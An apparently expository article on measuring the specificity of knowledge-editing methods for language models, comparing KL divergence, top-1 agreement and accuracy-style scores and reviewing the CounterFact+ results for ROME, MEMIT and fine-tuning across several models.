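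Teacher forcing makes the later tokens of an answer easy to predict, so those positions add almost nothing to target KL and lower the average. This matters more on zsRE than on CounterFact. In the sample used by Jeong and colleagues, 77% of the zsRE edit targets have more than one token, compared with 1.3% of the CounterFact targets.

### Averages and percentiles

A single average can hide how the change is spread over the prompts. Jeong and colleagues compute their main figures by adding up the divergence at all positions and dividing by the number of tokens, which gives longer texts more weight. In a second analysis, they average within each prompt and then examine the spread across prompts. After the 3,000 CounterFact edits with KLOD, the median non-target KL was 0.17 nats, the mean 0.36 and the 99th percentile 3.1. The model's outputs had therefore changed little on most prompts and a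 lot on a minority. After the same edits with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning editor without the KL penalties, the median was 8.4 and the mean 8.6, so the change on a typical prompt was close to the average.

Upper percentiles are often more useful than the mean for measuring specificity. If one prompt in a hundred shifts by 3 nats and the others don't shift at all, the mean is 0.03 nats, which looks harmless.

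### Perplexity on ordinary text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote, such as a set of encyclopedia articles. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Researchers compute perplexity before and after the edit and look for a rise. They need no neighborhood prompts and only have to keep one number from the pre-edit model.

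The logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities is the average of $\ln(P/P^*)$ over the text. KL divergence uses the same log ratio but averages it over every possible next token, not just the one that actually comes next. If the text came from the pre-edit model, the expected value of this logarithm would be the average KL divergence over the text's positions. On human text, the logarithm can even be negative, since an edit may improve some predictions, and these gains cancel losses elsewhere.

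Perplexity therefore detects broad damage to a model's command of language but is poor at detecting narrow damage. If an edit ruins the prediction of 50 names in a sample of 100,000 tokens, raising the loss on each by 5 nats, the average loss rises by 0.0025 nats and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.05.

### Who reports these measures in 2026

Some papers on new editors now report distribution-based results alongside the usual scores. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents JNO, an editor that determines the change to a fact together with changes to related facts and rejects edits that look too risky. Its main tables still use specificity scores based on listed answers, but an appendix adds KL divergence and top-1, top-5 and top-10 overlap for Llama 3 8B, in the form that Liu and colleagues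 proposed.

Top-1 agreement and KL divergence show a much larger difference between JNO and AlphaEdit than specificity does. On zsRE, their specificity scores differ by less than five points, at 35.6% for JNO and 31.1% for AlphaEdit. Top-1 agreement with the pre-edit model is 76.8% for JNO and 32.4% for AlphaEdit, and KL divergence is 0.15 and 0.93 nats respectively. Declining edits explains only part of this difference, because JNO still reaches 67.4% agreement and 0.24 nats with that step switched off. For MEMIT on CounterFact, Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report a KL divergence of 0.43, although they used different samples of edits. Results from different groups can evidently be compared when the groups compute the divergence in the same direction, at the same position and with the same method of summing.

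Jeong and colleagues use KL divergence both to train KLOD and to evaluate it. A low divergence on the edited prompts is unsurprising, since training minimises it there. Their results on unrelated prompts are better evidence, because those prompts are not used in training.

### When a new distribution is the aim

All of these measures count any change from the pre-edit distribution against the edit, but sometimes the user wants the distribution to change. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduced SoftEdit for questions with several plausible answers, such as a diagnosis on which doctors disagree. An edit consists of a question, a set of answers and a probability for each answer, estimated from what people said. An ordinary edit is the special case in which one answer has a probability of 1.

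The editor minimises the KL divergence from the human probabilities to the model's probabilities for the first token of each answer. A second term trains the model to complete the rest of each answer correctly. This direction of the divergence is suitable because it is large when the model gives very little probability to an answer that people do give. For example, if six people in ten call a car blue and four call it teal, a conventional edit to "blue" might leave the model with a probability of 0.99 for blue and 0.01 for teal. An accuracy-style score would count that as a complete success, but the divergence from the human answers is about 1.2 nats.

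SoftEdit still has to avoid spreading the new distribution to questions where it doesn't belong. Qiu and colleagues compared the answer distributions of similar questions, scoring each match as one minus the Jensen–Shannon measure, and found that close questions can have very different distributions. They therefore also train on prompts that state one of the answers before repeating the question, where that answer should get nearly all the probability. The edit is meant to correct the pre-edit model's distribution for the edited question, so that distribution can't serve as the reference there, but the pre-edit model is still a sensible reference for unrelated questions.

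## How a success threshold hides a change

A specificity score can stay high while an edit changes the model's output on every test prompt. The argument for this runs as follows.

1. Specificity means that an edit leaves the model's behaviour on other prompts unchanged.
2. A model's behaviour on a prompt includes its whole next-token distribution.
3. An accuracy-style score keeps one yes-or-no fact about that distribution.
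4. Many different distributions share that fact, so two models can behave differently and still get the same score.

The last step is hard to dispute, because a distribution over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 49,999 numbers that can vary freely, while a pass-or-fail mark has only two possible values. But this only proves that large hidden changes are possible. Experiments are needed to find out how often real editors cause them, and the premises are open to question.

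### What should stay unchanged

Liu and colleagues define specificity by comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit, without reference to a right answer. This definition is better for judging editors, because an editor that changes the Louvre's location in the model has no information about the Eiffel Tower. If the edit also corrects a mistake about the Eiffel Tower, that is luck, and it could just as easily have introduced one. Someone choosing a model to use may reasonably care more about the number of right answers, and could see a lucky correction as harmless.

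It is less obvious that behaviour includes the whole distribution. Under greedy decoding, the program picks the most probable token at every step. If "Paris" is still the most probable token after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the user sees "Paris" both before and after the edit, even if its probability has halved.

Sources disagree about how common greedy decoding is. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls it rare in practice. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) write that most applications sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, calls greedy decoding still widely used, but its evidence is that Google used it in its Gemini report and that standard programming interfaces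 offer it. Most chatbot users probably get sampled answers, while greedy decoding is common in evaluations.

Small shifts in probability can affect even users who rely on greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy runs across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. When the top two tokens had similar probabilities, rounding errors could swap their order, especially in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. An edit that narrows the top token's lead makes such swaps more likely.

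Some programs also use the probability of an answer, for example to send doubtful cases to a person. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested whether these probabilities still matched accuracy on edited facts. On reworded prompts, ROME and IKE left most models underconfident, because accuracy rose more than the probabilities did. They suggest this may be because an edit succeeds once the new answer is far enough ahead of the others, so the editing method need not raise its probability further. They tested edited facts, not neighborhood prompts, but a pass-or-fail score would miss such a change on either.

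When people disagree about the answer, the user wants the distribution over answers. Qiu and colleagues therefore report soft locality as well as ordinary locality. Soft locality measures whether questions similar to the edited one keep their own distributions.

The whole distribution therefore matters to anyone who samples, reads probabilities or asks contested questions. With greedy decoding, a change that leaves the top token the same at every position does not alter the output, although it may make that token easier to displace later. The right test for greedy decoding would be top-1 agreement over the whole reply. The Neighborhood Score is unsuitable even here because it compares only "Paris" with "Rome", so a prompt can pass when "London" is more likely than both.

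### Three changes to one prompt

Suppose researchers edit a language model to give Rome as the Louvre's location, then test it on the neighborhood prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The table shows three invented changes in the next-token probabilities.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
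| "France" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | in rest | in rest |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | in rest | in rest |
| "Rome" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Rest | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Neighborhood Score | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Neighborhood Magnitude | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.01 | –0.01 |
| Top token | "Paris" | "Paris" | "Paris" | "Paris" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
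| Total variation distance | | 0.40 | | 0.28 | | 0.01 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0.39 | | 0.43 | | 0.0003 |

"Rest" stands for many small tokens. In case A they reach 0.45 together, but each one is still far less probable than "Paris". The KL divergences, from the pre-edit to the edited model, are

$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad 0.60\ln 2 + 0.20\ln 2 + 0.01\ln 0.2 + 0.09\ln 0.2 = 0.39\\
B:&\quad 0.35\ln 5 + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.38} = 0.43\\
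C:&\quad 0.31\ln\tfrac{0.31}{0.30} + 0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.31} = 0.0003.
\end{aligned}$$

Treating the rest as a single token can lower the computed divergence but never raise it. By the log-sum inequality, the terms for the individual tokens in a group add up to at least the term for the whole group, and the two are equal only if every token's probability changed by the same factor. In case B, if half of the rest stays at 0.05 while the other half grows from 0.05 to 0.33, the group still goes from 0.10 to 0.38, but the divergence is 0.47 nats instead of 0.43.

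A and B get a perfect Neighborhood Score and C fails, although the divergence in A is about 1,200 times that in C. The failure in C may not be real. Felicio (2026) notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that a model's raw token scores in BF16 move in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats. "Paris" and "Rome" are only about 0.03 nats apart in C, so rounding alone could decide which comes first.

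### Where the information goes

The Neighborhood Score and the Neighborhood Magnitude miss the change in Case B because they use only the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome", which add up to just 0.41. The share on other tokens is probably larger on real prompts. In unedited GPT-J, the right answer was only 7.3 percentage points more probable than the edit target on average, and CounterFact's edit targets are meant to be improbable, so most of the probability must usually have been on other tokens.

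In case A, the Neighborhood Magnitude falls from 0.59 to 0.25 as the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks. The Neighborhood Score stays the same because it depends only on whether that lead is above zero.

A large test set recovers some of the information that the threshold discards, because the prompts lie at different distances from it. Suppose the right answer leads by less than 0.10 on 50 of 1,000 prompts, with the leads spread evenly over that range. An edit that reduces every lead by 0.02 then makes about 10 of these prompts fail, and the score drops by one percentage point. A general drift towards the edit target therefore affects the score, but only through the few prompts near the threshold. The other 950 prompts lose just as much of their lead without affecting the score.

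Comparing the output with a listed answer instead of the pre-edit model's output also hides changes on prompts the model already failed. Say the pre-edit model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "France", which is true, but the dataset lists "Paris". If an edit changes the answer to "Berlin", an exact-match score stays the same, because the prompt fails both before and after the edit. If the edit changes it to "Paris", the score improves. A score can therefore rise while a model moves away from its old behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, MEMIT raised S-accuracy from 21.3% to 23.4% but changed the top token on almost a quarter of the prompts.

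### Changes that cancel

Averaging over prompts can hide changes even when the mark for each prompt is informative. Suppose that a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After an edit, 10 of its right answers turn wrong and 10 of its wrong answers turn right. Accuracy is still 70%, although 20 answers changed. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this as an exact formula,

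$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ the number whose mark changed and $f$ the share of those changes that were improvements. Here $V$ is 20 and $f$ is one half, so the second term is zero. With 15 answers turning wrong and 5 turning right, $f$ would be one quarter and accuracy would fall by 10 points.

Changes cancel when equal numbers of prompts switch from fail to pass and from pass to fail, so the number that can cancel depends on the starting score. If a model passes 83 of 100 prompts, only 17 can switch from fail to pass, so at most 34 results can change without moving the score. If it passes 50, all 100 could. Top-1 agreement avoids this problem because the pre-edit model starts at 100%, so agreement can only fall. Average KL divergence also avoids it because no prompt can contribute a negative amount. Changes can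 still cancel in the Neighborhood Magnitude, where a gain of 0.30 on one prompt offsets a loss of 0.30 on another.

Researchers have found such cancellation in compressed models. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which changes them slightly. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantization schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of change roughly balanced because the models were less sure of their wrong answers. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 chat model gave its first choice an average lead of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Counting wrong answers that changed into other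 wrong answers would have raised the number of changes by 19% to 43%, depending on the task. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, later compared which questions the original and quantized models both answered correctly, and also found changes even where accuracy and perplexity stayed steady.

Gains and losses may not cancel as neatly after an edit as they do after compression, because an edit pushes the model towards one particular answer. On neighborhood prompts, most changes should favour the edit target and lower the score. The random questions in zsRE are unrelated to the target, so gains and losses are probably closer to balanced. Researchers can check either case by recording whether the model succeeds on each prompt before the edit and counting how many of these results change afterwards.

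### What a small divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence guarantees that the top token stays first, whereas an unchanged top token doesn't guarantee a small divergence. To prove the guarantee, let $i$ be the pre-edit model's top token, with a lead of $m$ over the runner-up. Suppose that after the edit some other token $j$ has caught up, so that $P^*(j) \ge P^*(i)$. Then

$$m \;\le\; P(i) - P(j) \;\le\; \big[P(i) - P^*(i)\big] + \big[P^*(j) - P(j)\big].$$

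The first bracket is the probability that $i$ lost, and the second is the probability that $j$ gained. Neither can exceed the total variation distance $T$, because $T$ equals the total loss of all the tokens that fell and also the total gain of all the tokens that rose. So $m \le 2T$, which is the step Felicio proves. Pinsker's inequality puts the KL divergence at no less than $2T^2$, and therefore

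$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*) \;\ge\; 2\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{m^2}{2}.$$

If the divergence is below $m^2/2$, no other token can have become as likely as the original top token. The same proof works for any two tokens, so if $m$ is instead the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", a divergence below $m^2/2$ guarantees a pass on the Neighborhood Score.

In case A, "Paris" leads "France" by 0.40 before the edit, so it remains the top token after any change below 0.08 nats. This bound is fairly close to the true minimum needed to remove the lead, which is 0.105 nats and moves both tokens to 0.40. In case B, the lead is only 0.05, so the bound is 0.00125 nats. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so a low average divergence doesn't guarantee that every top token stays the same.

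The reverse guarantee fails because the divergence can grow without limit while the top token stays the same. Suppose that in case B "France" falls to one in a million instead of 0.07, with the lost probability spread over the remaining tokens. "Paris" stays at 0.40 and "Rome" at 0.01, so the Neighborhood Score, the Neighborhood Magnitude and the top token are all unchanged, but the divergence is 4.3 nats. Each further thousandfold drop in "France" adds another 2.4 nats. The lead of "Paris" over the next token has grown from 0.05 to 0.26, so the answer under greedy decoding is more secure than before.

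Such extreme cases may be rare. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05, so at an average distance of 0.05 the top token changed at roughly 5% of positions. If edits behaved the same way, top-1 agreement over many positions would reveal most shifts, and the main problem would be scores that compare only two answers. But the explanation for this ratio depends on the disturbances resembling random noise. Felicio warns against assuming that it carries over to fine-tuning, and a targeted edit is even less like noise.

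### When the hidden part shows

A user who samples from the model can notice the change in case A, because the chance that the next word is "Rome" rises from 1% to 5%. If 20 people ask, the chance that at least one of them gets "Rome" rises from 18% to 64%. Lowering the temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, so the difference shrinks, and it disappears at zero temperature.

Research on unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model, offers a close parallel. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models for the new number of a Polish bus route after using several methods to try to remove the news story about it. With greedy decoding, one of these models produced only a line about the BBC and external websites, but at least one of 64 sampled answers contained the right number, 669. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model retrained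 without the story also produced 669 in one of its samples, and the old number was 666. But in wider tests on three benchmarks, the chance of at least one revealing answer rose sharply with the number of samples for almost all the methods.

Finding hidden changes by sampling takes many samples. Scholten and colleagues use sampled answers to calculate an upper bound on the probability of an unwanted answer. By their formula, if "Rome" never appears in 100 samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a one-token answer, researchers can read the exact probability from the model's output distribution after a single run, but longer answers can be worded in too many ways for this to work.

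A small shift also has more chances to affect a long answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once sampling had picked the first token of a supposedly forgotten answer, the model often produced the rest with high confidence. Similarly, a model that starts with "Rome" may go on to describe the Colosseum.

Users who decode greedily can notice changes in long answers too. If an edit changes the top token at 2% of positions, independently, a one-token test passes 98% of the time, but a 100-token reply stays the same only 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}$). Real changes tend to cluster, which would leave more replies untouched, and many altered replies would mean the same as before. The effect on quality is less clear. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade longer replies on a ten-point scale, 4-bit quantization lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score from 7.4 to 7.0 but raised a smaller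 one's from 6.5 to 6.8.

A change of context can turn a hidden shift into a wrong answer. In case A, "Paris" was 60 times as probable as "Rome" before the edit and is 6 times as probable after it. Adding a paragraph about Italy before the prompt might make "Rome" ten times as probable relative to "Paris" in both models. "Paris" would then still be 6 times as probable as "Rome" in the pre-edit model, but "Rome" would be more probable in the edited model, by 10 to 6. Real contexts won't have exactly the same effect on both models, but the example shows how the edited model can pass a test prompt by itself and fail it inside a longer text. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested for this by putting the edited statement in front of neighborhood prompts.

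Further edits can reduce the remaining lead in the same way. If a second edit reduced the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by another factor of ten, from 6:1 to 6:10, the prompt would fail. If the model were scored after each edit, the failure would seem to be due entirely to the second, although both edits reduced the odds by the same factor.

Earlier edits can also weaken the protection of old associations during later edits. MEMIT protects these associations using a sample of their keys, but changing one layer shifts the keys in the layers above it, even on prompts where the answer stays the same. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers commonly compute the sample once, before the first edit, and reuse it to save time. Later edits then protect keys that no longer exactly match the ones the model produces.

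## The 2023 test of ROME and MEMIT

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, and the edit affected sentences unrelated to museums. If the text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Words related to the city, such as "Vatican", became more likely too. The edit also raised the model's highest raw token score, so it did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome". The researchers call such side effects the problem of "loud facts".

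They found these failures by manually inspecting outputs, but a few striking examples can't show how common a problem is, so they built a larger test called CounterFact+.

### How the test works

CounterFact+ consists of CounterFact's neighborhood prompts with the edited statement placed in front. One CounterFact record changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English, and includes the neighborhood prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". In CounterFact+, this prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

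Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, making one edit at a time. They didn't run MEMIT on GPT-2 Medium. They calculated 99% confidence intervals by resampling the results 1,000 times and measuring how much the averages varied. The intervals for the Neighborhood Score extend only about half a percentage point either way. These intervals reflect chance differences between test prompts, but not the choice of models or editor settings.

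| Model and editor | Neighborhood Score, plain prompts | Neighborhood Score, CounterFact+ | KL, plain prompts | KL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unedited | 75% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 52% | 21% | 14 | 14 |
| ROME | 72% | 11% | 1.6 | 25 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 1.5 | 33 |
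| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 0.29 | 9.0 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.92 | 9.9 |

The KL divergences are in millionths, as reported. They are probably too small by a constant factor, so only their ratios are informative.

### A measure that misses changes

On plain prompts in GPT-2 XL, ROME and MEMIT have almost the same Neighborhood Score, at 76% and 77%, but ROME's KL divergence is five times MEMIT's. Both measures use the same prompts, so the contrast comes entirely from the choice of measure. The one-point gap in Neighborhood Score is probably real, since the confidence intervals don't overlap, but it is too small to suggest a fivefold difference in KL divergence.

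KL divergence doesn't always distinguish editors with the same score. In GPT-J, ROME and constrained fine-tuning both score 79% on plain prompts, and their divergences are about the same. Of the three measures, only the Neighborhood Magnitude differs between them, as it did in the ROME paper's own tests. Fine-tuning evidently changed the distribution about as much as ROME did, but had less effect on the probabilities of the two answers that the magnitude compares.

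### Prompts that miss the damage

On CounterFact+, the Neighborhood Score is enough to reveal the damage. In GPT-J, it falls from 79% to 33% for ROME and from 82% to 40% for MEMIT. The Neighborhood Magnitude also turns negative, reaching –12 points in GPT-J and –38 points in GPT-2 XL after ROME edits.

Even KL divergence can miss changes in an edited model if the prompts are unsuitable. Measured by KL divergence on plain prompts, ROME and constrained fine-tuning appear to disturb GPT-J about equally. When the edited statement is placed before the prompts, ROME's divergence is more than three times as high.

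A specificity test can therefore miss damage for two separate reasons. Its measure may discard the part of the output that changed, or its prompts may never lead the model to produce the outputs in which the damage would appear.

### Why fine-tuning comes out ahead

ROME or MEMIT has the best Neighborhood Score in each of the three models on plain prompts, but constrained fine-tuning scores highest in all three on CounterFact+. KL divergence gives nearly the same ranking on CounterFact+, except that MEMIT is slightly better than constrained fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL.

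Many of constrained fine-tuning's edits don't carry over to rewordings, so this result doesn't make it the better editor. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found a similar ranking in a test modelled on CounterFact+, described in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. With the edited statement placed before each prompt, GPT-J passed 65% of the prompts before editing, 56% after constrained fine-tuning, 39% after MEMIT and 33% after ROME. But on reworded versions of the edited prompt, constrained fine-tuning made the new answer more probable than the old one only 45% of the time, compared with 99% for ROME. An edit that the model has barely learned has little influence on other prompts, and Zhang and colleagues consider constrained fine-tuning's good results on side effects "less meaningful" because it does so poorly on rewordings.

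Fine-tuning's rank also depends on how tightly the constraint limits each weight. Without any constraint, the new answer was more probable than the original one on 98% of the rewordings, but the model passed only 5% of the prompts that began with the edited statement. ROME generalized about as well as unconstrained fine-tuning but did much better on these prompts.

This probably explains why Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking. In their version of the test on GPT-J, fine-tuning came last with 9%, against 50% for ROME and 60% for MEMIT. They called their fine-tuning method FT-L, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did, but its edits carried over to 98% of rewordings and left only 1% of answers to plain neighborhood prompts unchanged, much like Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning without a constraint.

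### Would the prefix mislead any model?

A false statement at the start of a prompt can mislead even an unedited model. The unedited GPT-J's score drops from 83% to 63% on CounterFact+. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect the cause is recency bias, a tendency to favour answers that appeared recently in the text.

The prefix lowers the score even in an unedited model. In GPT-J, the score falls by 20 points without an edit, 25 after constrained fine-tuning, 42 after MEMIT and 46 after ROME, so the prefix accounts for most of the loss after fine-tuning but less than half of the loss after MEMIT or ROME. In GPT-2 Medium, the score falls by 29 points without an edit and 31 after fine-tuning, so the prefix accounts for nearly all of the fine-tuned model's loss.

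KL divergence accounts for the prefix because it compares the original and edited models on the same text. Suppose the prefix "The Louvre is in Rome" led both models to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" at a probability of 0.5 and "Paris" at 0.3. The prompt would fail the Neighborhood Score before and after the edit. If the other probabilities also matched, the divergence would be zero, because the edit had not changed the model's predictions for this prompt. The results for GPT-2 Medium fit this reasoning. After fine-tuning, the divergence is the same with and without the prefix, but after ROME edits, the prefix raises it about sixteenfold.

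However, the prefix can also amplify a change that the edit had already made. The prefix makes the edit target more likely in any model, and the same shift in a token's raw score changes the distribution more when the token is already fairly likely. Suppose the edit multiplies the odds of "Rome" by ten and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. If "Rome" starts at 0.001, it rises to about 0.01, and the divergence is 0.007 nats. If the prefix has first raised "Rome" to 0.10, the same edit raises it to 0.53, and the divergence is 0.41 nats, about 60 times as high. A large increase in divergence on CounterFact+ therefore doesn't prove that the prefix caused a new change inside the model.

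Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that both effects occur. In the unedited GPT-J, the prefix raised the average probability of the edit target from 0.3% to 4.6%. After ROME edits, the prefix raised it from 2.5% to 26.1%. ROME therefore multiplied the odds of the edit target by about 8 without the prefix and 7 with it, which looks like amplification of an existing shift. In GPT-2 XL, ROME multiplied the odds by about 3 without the prefix and 15 with it, so there the prefix seems to have strengthened the effect of the edit itself. These calculations are rough because an average probability can depend heavily on a few prompts.

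*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It examines attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. In GPT-J edited with ROME, the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the edited subject in the prefix were too high. Copying the unedited model's attention weights into the edited model in ten consecutive layers lowered the probability of the edit target by 54% and raised that of the right answer by 29%. A good part of the damage therefore depends on the edited subject appearing in the text, and plain neighborhood prompts don't mention it.

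KL divergence also can't distinguish unwanted changes from differences that follow from the edit itself. "The Louvre is in Rome" contradicts what the unedited model learned, so that model may process the text that follows as less reliable or as fiction. The edited model wouldn't do this for the same reason, because the edit made it treat the statement as true. This difference could explain some of the divergence, but it wouldn't justify giving the Eiffel Tower's location as Rome.

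The damage may also be smaller for other kinds of facts. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-J with 2,532 records from zsRE and a collection of recent Wikipedia facts. The prefix lowered the unedited model's score from 73% to 35% and the ROME-edited model's score from 77% to 32%, so nearly all of the loss in this test came from the prefix.

### What later tests found

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested only small models that were already dated in 2023, with one edit at a time. They left tests on conversations for later work. Liu and colleagues have since tested newer models with 2,000 edits at once, but only on plain prompts. Like Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, other groups have put the edited statement before the prompt, but mostly with single edits.

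Wang and colleagues nearly reproduced the original result on all of CounterFact. In GPT-J, the prefix lowered the Neighborhood Score from 83% to 63% before editing and from 78% to 29% after ROME edits. The table shows Neighborhood Scores with the edited statement in front, combining Wang and colleagues' results on a smaller dataset with those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Study | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
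|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | Wang and colleagues | 56% | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Zhang and colleagues | 55% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Wang and colleagues | 62% | 30% | 38% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Zhang and colleagues | 58% | 47% | 25% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Wang and colleagues | 64% | 52% | 31% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Wang and colleagues | 63% | 56% | 36% |
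| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | Wang and colleagues | 58% | 9% | 16% |

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary signs that edits become more specific in larger models, though the unedited models also improved with size. The later results don't support that trend, since ROME did worst in GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the table.

The type of model seems to matter more than its size. In the four Llama-type models, ROME lost 7 to 12 points compared with the unedited model, while MEMIT lost 23 to 34. In the other three, ROME lost more than MEMIT. The 2023 ranking of MEMIT above ROME therefore doesn't hold in general. The reversal is unexplained, and it could come from the editors' settings as well as from the models.

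The problem also persists when MEMIT writes many facts into the model at once. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of facts and found only marginal differences from single edits.

Much of the damage is avoidable, however. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to ROME's search for the new value, to stop attention from concentrating on the edited subject. Zhang and colleagues trained the edited model to process the subject as an unedited model does when the prompt states the new fact. In GPT-J, each method recovered a little over half of what ROME had lost relative to the unedited model. The success rate on rewordings fell slightly, from over 99% to about 96%.

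Context can also undo the edit itself. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that the success rate of edits fell by 38% in Llama 3 and by 40% in Mistral when the text before the edited prompt contained the original object. In the Louvre example, mentioning Paris earlier in the text could bring back the old answer.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. One edit makes the model answer that a boy's shoes in a picture are black. Several editing methods scored above 0.9 on the usual specificity tests, which use unrelated questions and pictures. Han and colleagues instead used questions and pictures similar to the edited ones. For example, when asked a reworded question about a boy with yellow shoes, the edited model still answered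 "black". Most methods scored below 0.5 on these tests, which count any answer other than the edited one as a pass. A model could therefore pass with a different wrong answer, so even these low scores may understate how much the edits changed.

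## The 2026 comparison of scores across ten editing methods

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published a broader comparison of specificity scores than the 2023 study. They first varied how strongly one editor protects unrelated facts and recorded how each score responded. Then they scored ten editors on two datasets and checked whether the rankings agreed.

In the 2026 comparison, researchers edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each time writing 2,000 facts from CounterFact or zsRE into the model in one batch. Editing in sequence would have changed the keys that later edits are supposed to protect, making it harder to link a score to the editor's settings. They avoided the newest models because those may have seen the test data in training.

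### Varying the preservation strength

The first experiment used only MEMIT and varied only the preservation strength $\lambda$, from a hundredth to a hundred times its usual value of 15,000. At each setting, Liu and colleagues measured the internal shift, which is how far the edit moves the edited layers' outputs for keys unrelated to the new facts. For the CounterFact edits in Llama, the average shift in layer 7 was 0.00017 at the strongest setting and 0.356 at the weakest, about 2,000 times as large.

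The table shows their results for Llama, with KL divergence in nats.

| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: C-accuracy | KL | Top-1 agreement | zsRE: T-accuracy | KL | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% | 42.2% | 0.448 | 56.0% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% |
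| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% | 43.1% | 0.761 | 38.4% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

At the usual setting, C-accuracy on CounterFact is only 1.6 points lower than before editing, although the model's top-ranked token changed on about 23% of the prompts. Across the ten-thousandfold range of $\lambda$, C-accuracy changes by 2.6 points, while top-1 agreement falls by 21 points and KL divergence grows to 37 times its smallest value.

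On zsRE, T-accuracy moves in the wrong direction, rising from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% at the usual setting, even though the first-ranked token changes on more than half the questions. If taken as a measure of specificity, this score would suggest that editing 2,000 facts had improved the model's knowledge of other facts.

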